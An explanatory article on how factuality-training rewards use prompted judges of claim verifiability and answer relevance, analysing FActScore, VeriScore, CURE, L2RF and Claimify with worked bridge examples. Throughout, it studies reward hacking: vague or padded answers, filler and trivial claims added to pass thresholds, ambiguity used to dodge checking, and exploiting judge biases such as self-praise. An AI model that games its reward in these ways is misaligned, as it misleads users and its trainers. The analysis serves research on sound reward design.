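# Judge prompts for claim verifiability and answer relevance as rewards in factuality training

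## Why a factuality score needs judges of verifiability and relevance

Factuality training is the further training of a language model so that its answers contain fewer false statements. It depends on an automatic score, because nobody can check by hand the thousands of answers that a model writes during training. The usual score is the share of an answer's claims that retrieved evidence confirms. A model can raise that share without becoming more accurate by writing sentences that no evidence could settle, or true sentences about something the user did not ask. Researchers have tried to prevent both with judges, which are language models prompted to return a verdict on a claim or on a whole answer. One prompt has the judge decide whether a claim is verifiable, meaning specific and objective enough that evidence could show it true or false. The other has the judge decide whether the answer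 is relevant to the question.

### Scoring a long answer

A program can score a one-word answer by comparing it with a reference answer. A biography or an explanation is harder to score because it mixes accurate and inaccurate statements, often within one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture in about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. It therefore scores units smaller than a sentence, as do later methods.

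A language model first splits the answer into claims, each a single statement that a reader could judge on its own. A retriever or search engine then fetches evidence for every claim, and a language model compares the two and labels the claim supported or unsupported. The rest is counting. If T is the number of claims extracted and F the number of supported ones, then

$$\text{factual precision} = \frac{F}{T}$$

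and F by itself is the detail level. Precision alone favours short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer with one correct fact and an answer with fifty correct facts both have perfect precision, although the long one is much harder to write. Their training method goes by the name L2RF in some later work and FactGRPO in other work.

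FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) searches Google instead, and adds one step that rewrites vague references and another that drops claims not worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore in response to both. It also searches Google but extracts only verifiable claims. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name.

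An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Human annotators working for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results and found 176 supported, only 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. VeriScore merges the contradicted and inconclusive cases into one unsupported class, so a true claim that the search fails to confirm lowers the score as much as a fabricated one. The score also depends on the source used to check claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently reproduced five training methods and checked the same biography claims separately against web search and the person's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every model that answered at length.

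In an invented example, a user asks about the Harnsey Bridge, and the model replies, "Ada Pell designed the Harnsey Bridge. It opened in 1911 and has five stone arches. There is a quiet dignity about it." The evidence confirms the designer and the arches but gives the opening year as 1913. No evidence could confirm or refute the remark about dignity, so an extractor like VeriScore's skips it. That leaves three claims, two of which are supported. The table compares this answer with three others the same model might have written.

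| Answer | Claims extracted | Supported claims (detail level) | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Fuller: adds, correctly, that the bridge carries the road to Oake | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Vague: replaces the year with "it opened at an important time for the region" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Padded: adds six true statements about how stone arches work | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |

Only the fuller answer gives the user more information about the bridge than the original, but it scores below both the vague answer and the padded one.

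### What precision leaves out

The vague answer gains because text that yields no claims counts toward neither F nor T. FActScore and SAFE avoid this problem by extracting everything, but they would then count "quiet dignity" as a claim, find no evidence for it and lower the original answer's score to 2/4. They would also penalize harmless content, such as Song and colleagues' example of an explanation that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. The comparison may well help a reader, but no search result will confirm it. Skipping such sentences is fairer to an honest writer, but it also leaves vagueness unpenalized. Other evaluations also skip some content. In *FactBench* (2024), a language model sorts the parts of an answer into types such as fact, claim, instruction, disclaimer and question, and only facts and claims are checked.

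How much text a factuality score doesn't cover varies widely with the kind of writing. In GPT-4's answers, VeriScore's extractor found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence of biography and 0.03 per sentence of fiction. If an answer contains no verifiable claims, the evaluator has to decide how to score its precision. Amatya and colleagues set it to zero. Under that rule, one of their trained models, which had come to give one-word answers, had a precision of 0.101 on a set of fact-seeking instructions. Excluding the answers without claims raised it to 0.781.

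Some factuality metrics check relevance and others don't. The human annotators for FActScore could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and such facts lowered a model's score. For ChatGPT, 50.0% of facts were supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the remainder. Its score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by the sum of those three figures. The automatic version of FActScore presents each fact to a language model with the words "True or False?", so a true but irrelevant fact earns full credit. SAFE reintroduced a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left it out of VeriScore, arguing that it was slow and expensive and that it discarded verifiable claims.

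Chen and colleagues describe the extreme to which this could lead, a model that answers every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article. Its answers would be useless despite their very high precision and detail level. A milder form of the problem appeared in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

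Amatya and colleagues use the term *filler claims* for claims that are supported but irrelevant. For every method that gave long answers, they found filler claims in about two fifths of those answers. When they gave no credit for irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the fact-seeking instructions. Those drops are upper bounds because the language model that filtered the claims was too strict. In a human audit, the annotators' consensus confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels.

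Even a perfect verifiability judge would not fix a related weakness. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could reach perfect precision by repeating ten times that he is a human. The statement is verifiable and about the right person. Whether a relevance judge would penalize it depends on how the judge's prompt defines relevance.

### The parts of a judge prompt

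A judge prompt usually opens with an instruction that states the task. The criteria follow, defining the terms of the verdict and often listing things to disregard. Some prompts include worked examples with the correct verdicts. The prompt then specifies an output format. A parser, usually a few lines of code, finds the verdict in the judge's reply and converts it to a number.

Not every prompt has all of these. FActScore's verification prompt contains little more than some retrieved passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". Its parser compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words or, where a commercial model hides those probabilities, looks for either word in the reply. L2RF's relevance prompt is much longer. It instructs the judge to write its own answer to the user's question and then decide which of the two answers it was given is better. The criteria include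 not concentrating on factual accuracy and not being influenced by length. The prompt has no examples, and the verdict must be the letter A or B in a fixed set of brackets and tags. VeriScore's extraction prompt, however, relies heavily on examples.

The parser can matter as much as the prompt's wording. A judge's reply sometimes doesn't follow the required format, so the programmer has to choose a default score for such replies, and that score counts as much in training as a real verdict.

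### From a verdict to a reward

When a judge only evaluates finished answers, its mistakes are measurement errors, and some cancel out. Min and colleagues found that their best automatic estimators came within 2 points of the human score despite errors on individual facts. One was worse than ChatGPT at judging single facts but gave a more accurate overall score for two of the three models tested, because it erred about equally in both directions.

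When a judge's verdict serves as a reward, the model being trained, called the *policy*, learns to produce more answers like those that scored well. If the judge scores some style of answer too generously, the policy produces more of that style, and the judge's error, rare at first, becomes common.

L2RF and CURE, a training method from April 2026, both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It works as follows:

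1. The policy writes a group of N answers, or *rollouts*, to the same prompt.
2. The reward function gives each rollout a score, r.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each individual score. The difference is the rollout's *advantage*:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

4. An update makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model restrain the change.

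The original algorithm also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Chen and colleagues, who use four rollouts per prompt, omit this division, following a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that scores on a very easy or very hard prompt may be almost identical, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation can make training unstable.

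If the four answers about the Harnsey Bridge form one group and precision is the whole reward, their average reward is 0.83. The original answer has an advantage of −0.16 and the fuller one −0.08, while the vague answer gets +0.17 and the padded one +0.06. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to give vague or padded answers and less likely to give the most informative answer of the four.

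Subtracting the group's average reward also determines which judge errors affect training. If a judge scores every rollout in a group 0.1 too high, the average also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. If it is lenient towards only some rollouts, the advantages change, and the policy can learn to write the kind of answer the judge overrates.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. Every label in the bridge example is correct, and the vague and padded answers win because of what the score omits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, includes exploiting such omissions in its definition of reward hacking. A model can also exploit a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues,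 2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and calls it hacking when the bias part grows while true quality stalls or falls. To observe this directly, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer praised itself. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with it. Hacking did not appear in two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset they tried, so it is not inevitable, at least within a training run of limited length.

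Liu and Wang (2026), who introduced CURE in *Think Through Uncertainty*, argue that without a relevance judge the policy may maximise its reward by writing correct but irrelevant statements. CURE gives the factuality reward only to answers that pass three judges: one for relevance, one for verifiability, and one that compares the answer's claims with the model's own reasoning. L2RF relies on VeriScore's extractor for verifiability and adds the relevance judge's verdict to the reward as a separate term. Both methods use prompted language models as judges, and the policy may learn to exploit their biases.

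## How a judge decides whether a claim is verifiable

CURE's verifiability judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from which Liu and Wang also train their main policy. It receives one claim at a time, without the user's question, the rest of the answer or any search results, and answers yes or no. Its verdict can therefore depend only on the claim's wording, the prompt and what the model learned in training.

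Researchers broadly agree on what such a judge should look for. *FactBench* defines a verifiable statement as one with enough information to guide fact-checkers. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) look for statements that empirical evidence could objectively show to be true or false. Both draw on AFaCTA, a 2024 method for finding factual claims in text. Song and colleagues instead borrow from linguistics and define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with every detail of time, place or identity that a reader needs to pick it out in the real world. For example, a named person founding a company in a given year is an event, and a town lying in a certain county is a state.

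None of these definitions requires the claim to be true. All of them are easy to apply to names and dates but hard to apply to predictions, comparisons, hedged statements and value judgements. The methods differ mainly in how they handle these harder cases.

### The criteria in CURE's prompt

The prompt first tells the judge to decide from the claim's own content, without external evidence. It then gives five criteria:

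1. *Specificity and clarity.* The claim identifies its entities and avoids vague terms. A phrase like "the war", with no sign of which war, makes a claim unverifiable.
2. *Objectivity.* The claim contains no personal judgement. Words such as "attractive", "suitable" and "significant" rule it out unless the claim defines them in measurable terms.
3. *Factual statement.* The claim asserts something about past or present events, conditions or characteristics.
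4. *Conditional scenarios.* A claim of the form "if X were to happen, Y would occur" counts as verifiable, because a judge can assess its logic and plausibility.
5. *No subjectivity and no hypotheticals without conditions.* Speculation about the future is unverifiable if the claim states no condition.

The specificity and objectivity criteria each have an exception. An ambiguous or subjective term still counts as specific if it implies "a measurable tendency, direction, or economic feasibility", and the prompt gives "more viable" as an example. Phrases like "more suitable" and "more viable" can also count as objective if the claim rests on economic, physical or scientific factors that someone could assess.

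After the criteria, the prompt lists four steps: read the claim, apply the criteria, decide, and explain the decision. The worked examples, however, put the explanation before the verdict, so a judge that imitates them will explain first. The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes before it.

Liu and Wang give an example of a claim that the test should catch. A user asked for the next three items in a series beginning with hydrogen, lithium and boron. After its initial supervised training, the policy produced the claim that the series starts with the first three elements of the periodic table, with a confidence of 0.99. Someone who reads only that claim can't tell which series it is about. (It is also wrong, since the second element is helium.) Liu and Wang want to remove such claims before they train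 for accuracy, because a search can't label them reliably and wrong labels add noise to the reward.

### Where the prompt came from

Liu and Wang write that they took the prompt from *FactBench*, which Wang also co-wrote. None of the prompts printed in the *FactBench* preprint matches it, but two use the same name for the statement placeholder, which is consistent with a common origin. The preprint instead uses a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, to split the whole answer into parts and sort them by type in the same step. The model labels objective statements "Fact" and possibly subjective ones "Claim". In one worked example, the memory bandwidth of a graphics card is a Fact, and the remark that two cards differ by a "relatively small" amount is a Claim.

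Both kinds go on to a web search, after which the model can still label a statement undecidable. *FactBench* can therefore be lenient at the start, because uncheckable statements can still be identified after the search. For instance, two Llama models recommended the same handbook for the Debian operating system. One called it a guidebook of Debian basics, and the pipeline labelled that supported. The other called it a "solid foundation" for understanding the basics, and the pipeline labelled that undecidable because the search results praised the book but also criticised its lack of depth. CURE's judge has to decide whether a claim such as "solid foundation" is verifiable before any search takes place.

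*FactBench* had two annotators review each of 4,467 statements from 160 answers and mark a statement independent if it was both verifiable and self-contained. They agreed that 82.6% of the statements were independent, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The later conference version of *FactBench* also reports correlations with human labels of 0.97 for factual statements and 0.73 for non-factual ones, but those concern the labels given after the search. Neither the preprint nor the CURE paper compares the yes-or-no prompt's verdicts with human ones. CURE's judge has about a ninth as many parameters as the model *FactBench* used, so the human results would be weak evidence for it anyway.

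### Three hedged examples

The prompt's worked examples are all hedged statements, so they show where it draws the line in difficult cases.

The first claim is that the price of gold "could drop" if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The prompt labels this claim verifiable, with the explanation that the condition lets a judge assess its logic using economic principles. But a claim is verifiable only if evidence could show it false, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would refute this one. Even if demand vanished and the price rose, it could still be true that the price could have dropped. A judge can assess whether the claim is plausible, but that is an easier standard to meet than verifiability.

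The next example is the claim that "Gold could be more viable for use in consumer electronics" if its price drops. This claim is also judged verifiable. According to the explanation, "more viable" might seem subjective, but it refers to a measurable tendency, economic feasibility.

The last example is the claim that obese people who develop no metabolic problems may be healthy. The prompt labels it unverifiable, on the grounds that "healthy" is undefined and therefore subjective. But "healthy" is at least as easy to measure as "viable". A doctor could look at blood pressure, blood sugar or life expectancy, and a single person who met the chosen standard would prove the claim, since it says only that such a case is possible. The prompt therefore applies a stricter standard to "healthy" than to "viable". Its exceptions mention economic feasibility and the phrase "more viable", so whoever wrote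 them may have been fitting the rules to the gold examples.

### How far the exceptions reach

The objectivity criterion requires a claim to define its evaluative words, but the exception for "more viable" requires only that the claim imply a measurable trend. The judge has to choose the measure. For gold in electronics, it could be the cost per device, the conductivity per dollar or the number of products sold, and these could give different answers. Almost any comparative implies a direction, so "safer", "more useful" and "more suitable" could all qualify if the context is economic, physical or scientific. For example, "The Harnsey Bridge is more suitable for lorries since its repair" can pass, although it gives no weight limit and is as vague as "The Harnsey Bridge is suitable for lorries", which fails.

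The rule for if-then claims allows even more. "The Harnsey Bridge will revive trade in Oake" fails because it is speculation without a condition, while "If more lorries used it, the Harnsey Bridge could revive trade in Oake" passes. Yet the first is easier to check, because anyone can look at Oake's trade figures in a few years. The second may never be tested, since the lorries may never come, and even if they come and trade doesn't revive, "could" keeps the claim from being proven false. The prompt doesn't require the condition to be likely, specific or observable.

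A judge has good reason to admit some conditional claims. Any laboratory can test "If air pressure falls, water boils at a lower temperature", and a rule against all conditionals would penalise much scientific explanation. A narrower rule could apply the other criteria to the consequence. A lower boiling point would pass because a thermometer can measure it, while "could revive trade" would fail.

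The prompt also doesn't rank its criteria, so the judge has no guidance when they conflict. Suppose a policy rewrote the obesity claim as "If an obese person never developed metabolic problems, that person could be healthy." The rule on conditional scenarios would admit this sentence, but the objectivity criterion would exclude it because "healthy" is still undefined.

The exceptions don't affect plain opinions, forecasts without conditions, or claims about names and dates, but they nearly reverse the criteria for comparatives and if-then claims. A policy that learned to phrase its vague statements in these two forms could still have them judged verifiable while telling the user very little.

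### Four claims about a bridge

The table applies the criteria literally to four claims about the invented Harnsey Bridge. As before, the evidence gives 1913 as the opening year.

| Kind of claim | Claim | Verifiable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise falsehood | The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1911. | Yes | It names the bridge, the event and the year |
| Vague truth | The Harnsey Bridge opened at an important time for the region. | No | "Important" has no measurable definition |
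| Opinion | The Harnsey Bridge is the loveliest bridge in the county. | No | "Loveliest" is a personal judgement |
| Unresolved reference | It has five stone arches. | No | "It" could be any structure |

A precise but false claim should count as verifiable, because the search that follows is meant to find the error. Without the ban on outside evidence, a judge with the right year in its training data might answer no just because the claim is wrong, and CURE would record a factual error as a lack of verifiability.

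The vague truth comes from the answer that gained most when precision was the whole reward, so the prompt does reject the plainest form of that trick. A slightly different claim, "The Harnsey Bridge opened at a time of growing trade in the region", would pass. The exceptions allow it because it implies a direction in an economic context, even though it specifies neither the period nor the amount of growth. The opinion can also be reworded to pass. "Many visitors call the Harnsey Bridge lovely" is a statement about visitors, which a survey could test.

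The claim that calls the bridge "it" is true, and it was clear in the original text, where it followed a sentence that named the bridge. It fails because someone restated it without adding the name. Such failures can change a fact-checker's results. In *VeriFact* (2025), a study of claim extraction, people refined extracted facts by hand, and 24.9% of the refined facts then received a different correctness label. Under CURE, the policy writes its own list of claims, each of which must make sense alone, so the judge's verdict can train the policy to replace "it" with a name.

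### Judging without looking anything up

Running a judge on every claim in every rollout is practical if the judge needs no search. But a claim's wording isn't always enough to determine whether anyone could check it. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a systematic review of sex differences in nicotine's reinforcing effects appeared in a named journal in 2019. The claim includes a topic, a journal and a year, so a judge that sees only the text would probably label it verifiable. Annotators with search results found it too general to verify because it doesn't identify the review.

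A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a verifiable claim. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. Under a literal reading of CURE's prompt, this claim fails because "the court" is as ambiguous as "the war". In practice, only the United States Supreme Court fits the description, so a fact-checker would have no difficulty checking the claim.

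They also describe a claim that looks complete and isn't: "John Smith supports government regulations". The source sentence was about his comments on a podcast about electric vehicles. A search might find him opposing regulation of artificial intelligence or health care and return a verdict of false, which would say nothing about the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson conclude that missing context may become visible only after the fact-check, and they propose a test that includes one:

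1. Take the extracted claim, C, and write a second version, C<sub>max</sub>, with as much context as the source provides.
2. Search separately for evidence about each version.
3. Compare the verdicts. If one version finds support and the other doesn't, C left out something that mattered.

Even when the verdicts on C and C<sub>max</sub> match, the evidence found for C may be about the wrong subject. "Miller has been described as an architect" might find support on a page about a John Miller who designs buildings, when the source called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The test therefore also checks whether the evidence found for C supports C<sub>max</sub>. It takes two searches and up to three comparisons per claim, which is manageable for comparing extraction methods but requires a lot of computation in a reward that a training run calculates many thousands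 of times.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to extract claims, judge their verifiability and check them all at once, with about 4,000 tokens of Google results in its input. This is faster than older metrics, which can take more than 100 seconds per answer. The combined task was too complex for the commercial models tested with a few examples in the prompt, so this approach needs a specially trained judge. Unlike CURE's judge, this one may also label a claim unverifiable because the search missed the right page.

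### Testing during extraction

Other methods have no separate verifiability judge and instead test for verifiability while splitting the answer into claims. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, does both in one prompt, which returns either a list of verifiable claims or a statement that the sentence contains none. It ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinions. The prompt includes the neighbouring sentences and the user's question, if there is one. If there is no question, it also includes the first sentence of any paragraph longer than five sentences, to indicate the paragraph's topic.

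Three annotators compared the claims from VeriScore's extractor with SAFE's for 120 samples and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. SAFE won only 26 of the 360 individual judgements, and 19 of those were close calls. Its lists included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, so the comparison shows that VeriScore's extractor is better than SAFE's first two steps, but not how much the relevance check would have narrowed the gap.

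The window of neighbouring sentences can also be too short. An answer may introduce a person in its first paragraph and refer to her as "the engineer" in its fifth, well outside the window. *FactBench* criticises VeriScore for this and gives its own extractor the whole answer.

Metropolitansky and Larson, who call their extraction method Claimify, judge extraction by three standards. *Entailment* means the claims must be true if the source text is true. *Coverage* means the claims include all the verifiable information in the text and leave out the unverifiable information. *Decontextualization* means each claim contains the context it needs, which the two-version test above measures. They leave out atomicity, the idea that a claim should be as small as possible, because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into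 two useful claims, but further splitting could produce "California exists".

Claimify uses a separate prompt for each of three stages:

- *Selection.* The model keeps a sentence, drops it for having no verifiable content, or rewrites it to keep only the verifiable part.
- *Disambiguation.* The model looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows more than one reading. It may resolve an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
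- *Decomposition.* The model splits what remains into claims and puts any context it inferred in square brackets, so that a reader can see which words were not in the source.

Ambiguity in a sentence can make it unclear whether a claim is verifiable. For example, a sentence might report John's remarks about the support he received and end with "highlighting the importance of mentorship". That phrase could be part of what John said, which a fact-checker can look up, or the writer's own interpretation, which isn't a checkable fact. CURE's judge would never have to resolve this ambiguity, because it receives claims only after someone has chosen a reading.

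Metropolitansky and Larson also had three annotators mark whether each of 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.44 in the first practice round. After they discussed their disagreements and practised again, it rose to 0.72, and to 0.86 for the labels they felt confident about. People evidently need shared conventions to agree on what is verifiable, so a judge prompt has to spell those conventions out. Even a very good judge will disagree with some annotators on difficult cases.

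### A checklist with a gate

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, put the verifiability test inside a training reward. Their policy doesn't answer questions. It is a decomposer, a model that splits a given sentence into subclaims for a fact-checker. During training with GRPO, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judges every subclaim against five items and answers yes, no or not applicable:

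| Item | What the judge checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and verifiable | The subclaim is one full sentence making one verifiable proposition | Gate |
| Retrieval relevance | A reader could find the right evidence from the subclaim alone | 0.40 |
| Explicit references | It names its entities, events and relations | 0.30 |
| Sufficient qualifiers | It keeps any time, place, condition or attribution that it depends on | 0.15 |
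| No ungrounded additions | It adds nothing to the question, context or sentence | 0.15 |

A subclaim that fails the gate scores zero. For any other subclaim, the score is the weighted share of yes answers, leaving out the items that don't apply. The checklist reward is the geometric mean of the n subclaim scores:

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if subclaim } i \text{ fails the gate} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\sum_k w_k\, y_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{checklist}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n}$$

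Here y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and both sums run over the items that apply.

Suppose the sentence is "Ada Pell designed the Harnsey Bridge, which opened in 1911 and has a quiet dignity", and the decomposer writes three subclaims:

- "Ada Pell designed the Harnsey Bridge" passes the gate. It needs no qualifiers, so that item doesn't apply, and it gets a yes on the other three. Its score is 0.85/0.85 = 1.
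- "The bridge opened in 1911" also passes the gate. It loses the 0.40 for retrieval relevance and the 0.30 for explicit references, because a reader can't tell which bridge it means. It keeps the remaining 0.30.
- "The Harnsey Bridge has a quiet dignity" fails the gate and scores 0.

The product of the three scores is zero, so the reward is also zero. An ordinary average would have given 0.43. If the decomposer leaves out the remark about dignity, the reward is the square root of 1 × 0.30, or 0.55. If it also writes "the Harnsey Bridge" in full, the reward is 1. The wrong year doesn't affect the reward, because the decomposer's task is to restate the sentence faithfully, including any errors.

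CURE's criteria would reject "The bridge opened in 1911", while this checklist only lowers the score for the missing name. A partial score gives the policy something to improve on. One poor subclaim also lowers the geometric mean less in a longer list. If one of ten subclaims scores 0.30 and the rest are perfect, the mean is 0.89. A single zero, however, makes the mean zero regardless of the list's length.

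The checklist has no item for whether the subclaims cover the whole sentence, so on its own it would reward a decomposer that keeps the easiest fact and omits the rest. A second part of the reward discourages this by comparing the fact-checker's verdict on the subclaims with the known label of the sentence. A decomposer that omits the false part of a false sentence will usually get that label wrong. A third part, of equal weight, rewards correct formatting. When Magomere and colleagues added the checklist to the other two parts, macro-F1, an average of accuracy scores for the supported and unsupported labels, rose from 71.70 to 73.15 on biography sentences from Perplexity AI and from 66.10 to 67.23 on a set of ChatGPT answers. These are modest gains on test sets of 300 and 184 items, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gate from that of the weighted items.

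### What happens to an uncheckable claim

| Method | What the model sees when it judges | Consequence for an uncheckable claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | The sentence, its neighbours and the question | The extractor leaves it out |
| Claimify | The sentence, its context and the question | The extractor leaves it out, sometimes with the whole sentence |
| *FactBench* | The whole answer, then search results | If it reaches the search, it counts half as much as an unsupported claim |
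| CURE | The claim alone | It lowers the answer's share of verifiable claims, and a share of 0.7 or less rejects the answer |
| Magomere and colleagues | The subclaim, its source sentence, context and question | It reduces the checklist reward to zero |

Leaving out uncheckable claims, as VeriScore and Claimify do, let the vague answer about the Harnsey Bridge score highest on precision. Using Claimify's extractor in a reward would give a policy another way to avoid being checked. The extractor drops every sentence with an ambiguity it can't resolve, so a policy could keep a doubtful date from being checked by putting it in a sentence with an unclear "they", even though the date itself is checkable.

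Counting an uncheckable claim as a partial failure removes that advantage. *FactBench* uses its score to find questions that cause models trouble. Used as a training reward, the same score would sensibly rank supported claims highest, undecidable ones next and unsupported ones lowest. But undecidable claims are often true. Two annotators examined 570 of them and found 57% factual, which is why *FactBench* gives them half weight. The penalty would therefore often fall on accurate statements that the search couldn't confirm, and a policy might learn to avoid obscure subjects.

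Rejecting the whole answer gives the strongest incentive to write checkable claims. In the final stage of CURE's training, an answer that fails the verifiability threshold receives a reward of −1, however accurate the rest of it is. An earlier stage uses the share of verifiable claims directly as a reward. The threshold allows a few uncheckable claims, which are searched like any others. Magomere and colleagues allow none, which is reasonable for a decomposer because it can omit an opinion from its list. The same rule would be harsh on a model that answers questions, because it would lose the entire checklist reward for including one helpful analogy.

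The policy can also pass a threshold on the share of verifiable claims by adding trivial claims instead of removing uncheckable ones. If six of an answer's nine claims are verifiable, the share is 0.67 and CURE rejects the answer. If the policy adds "The Harnsey Bridge is a bridge" and "The Harnsey Bridge is a structure", the share rises to 8 out of 11, or 0.73, and the answer passes the verifiability threshold with all three uncheckable claims still in it. Both additions are specific, objective and factual, so a judge that evaluates each claim separately has no basis for rejecting them.

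## How a judge decides whether an answer is relevant

The claim "The Harnsey Bridge is a structure" passes a test of verifiability but is useless to someone who asked about the bridge. A judge can detect this only if it is given the question, and including the whole answer also helps. L2RF's relevance judge is given both the question and the policy's final answer, without the preceding reasoning. The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Chen and colleagues then train further. Liu and Wang use the same prompt, word for word, in CURE.

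Both papers call the verdict a measure of answer relevance, but the prompt never mentions relevance. Instead, the judge has to decide which of two answers is better.

### The steps of the L2RF prompt

The judge does four things in a single reply:

1. It writes its own answer to the user's question, as well as it can.
2. It states its criteria for a high-quality answer.
3. It compares the two answers in detail and explains how each one meets or misses those criteria.
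4. It gives a verdict: A if the policy's answer is better, B if its own is.

The judge decides which answer "better follows the user's instructions and provides a higher-quality answer". Beyond that, it chooses its own criteria. This lets it adapt to the question, since a good recipe needs clear steps and a good biography needs dates. But each rollout is judged in a separate call, so the criteria can change between answers to the same question. The judge might stress completeness for one rollout and clarity for the next, but GRPO compares the two rewards as if they measured the same thing.

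The rest of the instructions list what the judge should disregard. The judge need not focus on factuality and should not try to verify any facts. Chen and colleagues argue that even the best language models can't reliably assess the factuality of a long answer, because they hallucinate themselves. L2RF therefore leaves accuracy to a separate part of the reward, which uses web search. The judge should also ignore length and avoid favouring either answer or "certain names of the assistants". Neither answer comes with a name, so that last instruction probably comes from an older prompt for comparing two named assistants.

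A judge may consider accuracy even when its prompt tells it not to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar comparison to stop their policy from becoming too brief. Their judge compared each new answer with one from the model before reinforcement learning, and was supposed to reward higher information density and ignore accuracy. The answers gained hardly any claims. The researchers suspect that the older answers contained so many false claims that the judge kept choosing the newer ones, which were shorter and more accurate.

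### Why the judge writes the competing answer

Chen and colleagues say they chose this design to check whether training had made the policy less helpful than the base model, and a yes-or-no verdict is enough for that. If the two are equally helpful and the judge is impartial, the policy should win about half of the comparisons. A lower share would suggest that the policy had become less helpful.

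The other reason is practical, since generating the second answer for the comparison separately would have meant running another server for the base model during training. Having the judge write that answer avoids this, but the judge then has to be the base model, because a stronger judge would write a stronger answer than the base model's. Chen and colleagues found that the design worked reasonably well and did not try stronger judges.

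The practical argument is weaker than it looks, because the base model could answer every question once in advance. Neither the model nor the training questions change during training. This would take about 4,000 stored answers, one per question, whereas L2RF's judge writes a new answer for each of about 16,000 rollouts, four per question. Stored answers would also have let any model act as judge. The advantage of L2RF's method is that it needs only one prompt and no preparation.

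The guardrail has a flaw too. The judge writes its own answer with the policy's answer already in its prompt, and this can affect what it writes. Its answer may repeat facts from the policy's answer, copy its structure or be written to improve on it. It may also be shorter than usual because the comparison still has to follow. So the policy's answer isn't being compared with the one the base model would normally give a user. Chen and colleagues' final evaluation avoids this flaw and so provides a check on the guardrail. They obtained the base model's answers separately and had GPT-4o, a much stronger model, compare them with the policy's, using a prompt from AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

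### Relevance and overall preference

Suppose a user asks when the Harnsey Bridge opened, and the policy correctly replies, "The Harnsey Bridge opened in 1913." The judge's own answer gives the year as 1911 and adds a paragraph about the designer and the road to Oake. If the judge names completeness as a criterion, it will probably prefer its own answer, even though the policy's answer is entirely relevant. The wrong year won't count against the judge's answer because the judge isn't checking facts.

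A partly irrelevant answer can also beat the judge's own answer. Suppose the user wants a short history of the bridge, and the policy writes two sentences about it followed by six about how stone arches work. If the judge has no information about the bridge, its own answer may be a one-line apology. The policy's answer is better than that, even though most of it is irrelevant.

Judging answers by overall preference can also work against honesty. If a question asks about a bridge the model has never heard of, an answer that admits this may lose to one that invents a detailed history. The invented history stays on topic and reads well, and the prompt does not tell the judge to penalize falsehoods.

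However, a judge of overall quality can also penalise an answer that rambles, repeats itself or ignores half of the question. It would almost certainly reject the biography that only repeats that Joe Biden is a human. This breadth suits a guardrail against declining quality, but it is a problem in a test of relevance. When an answer loses, it is hard to tell whether it was off-topic, too thin, badly organised or only slightly worse than the judge's own.

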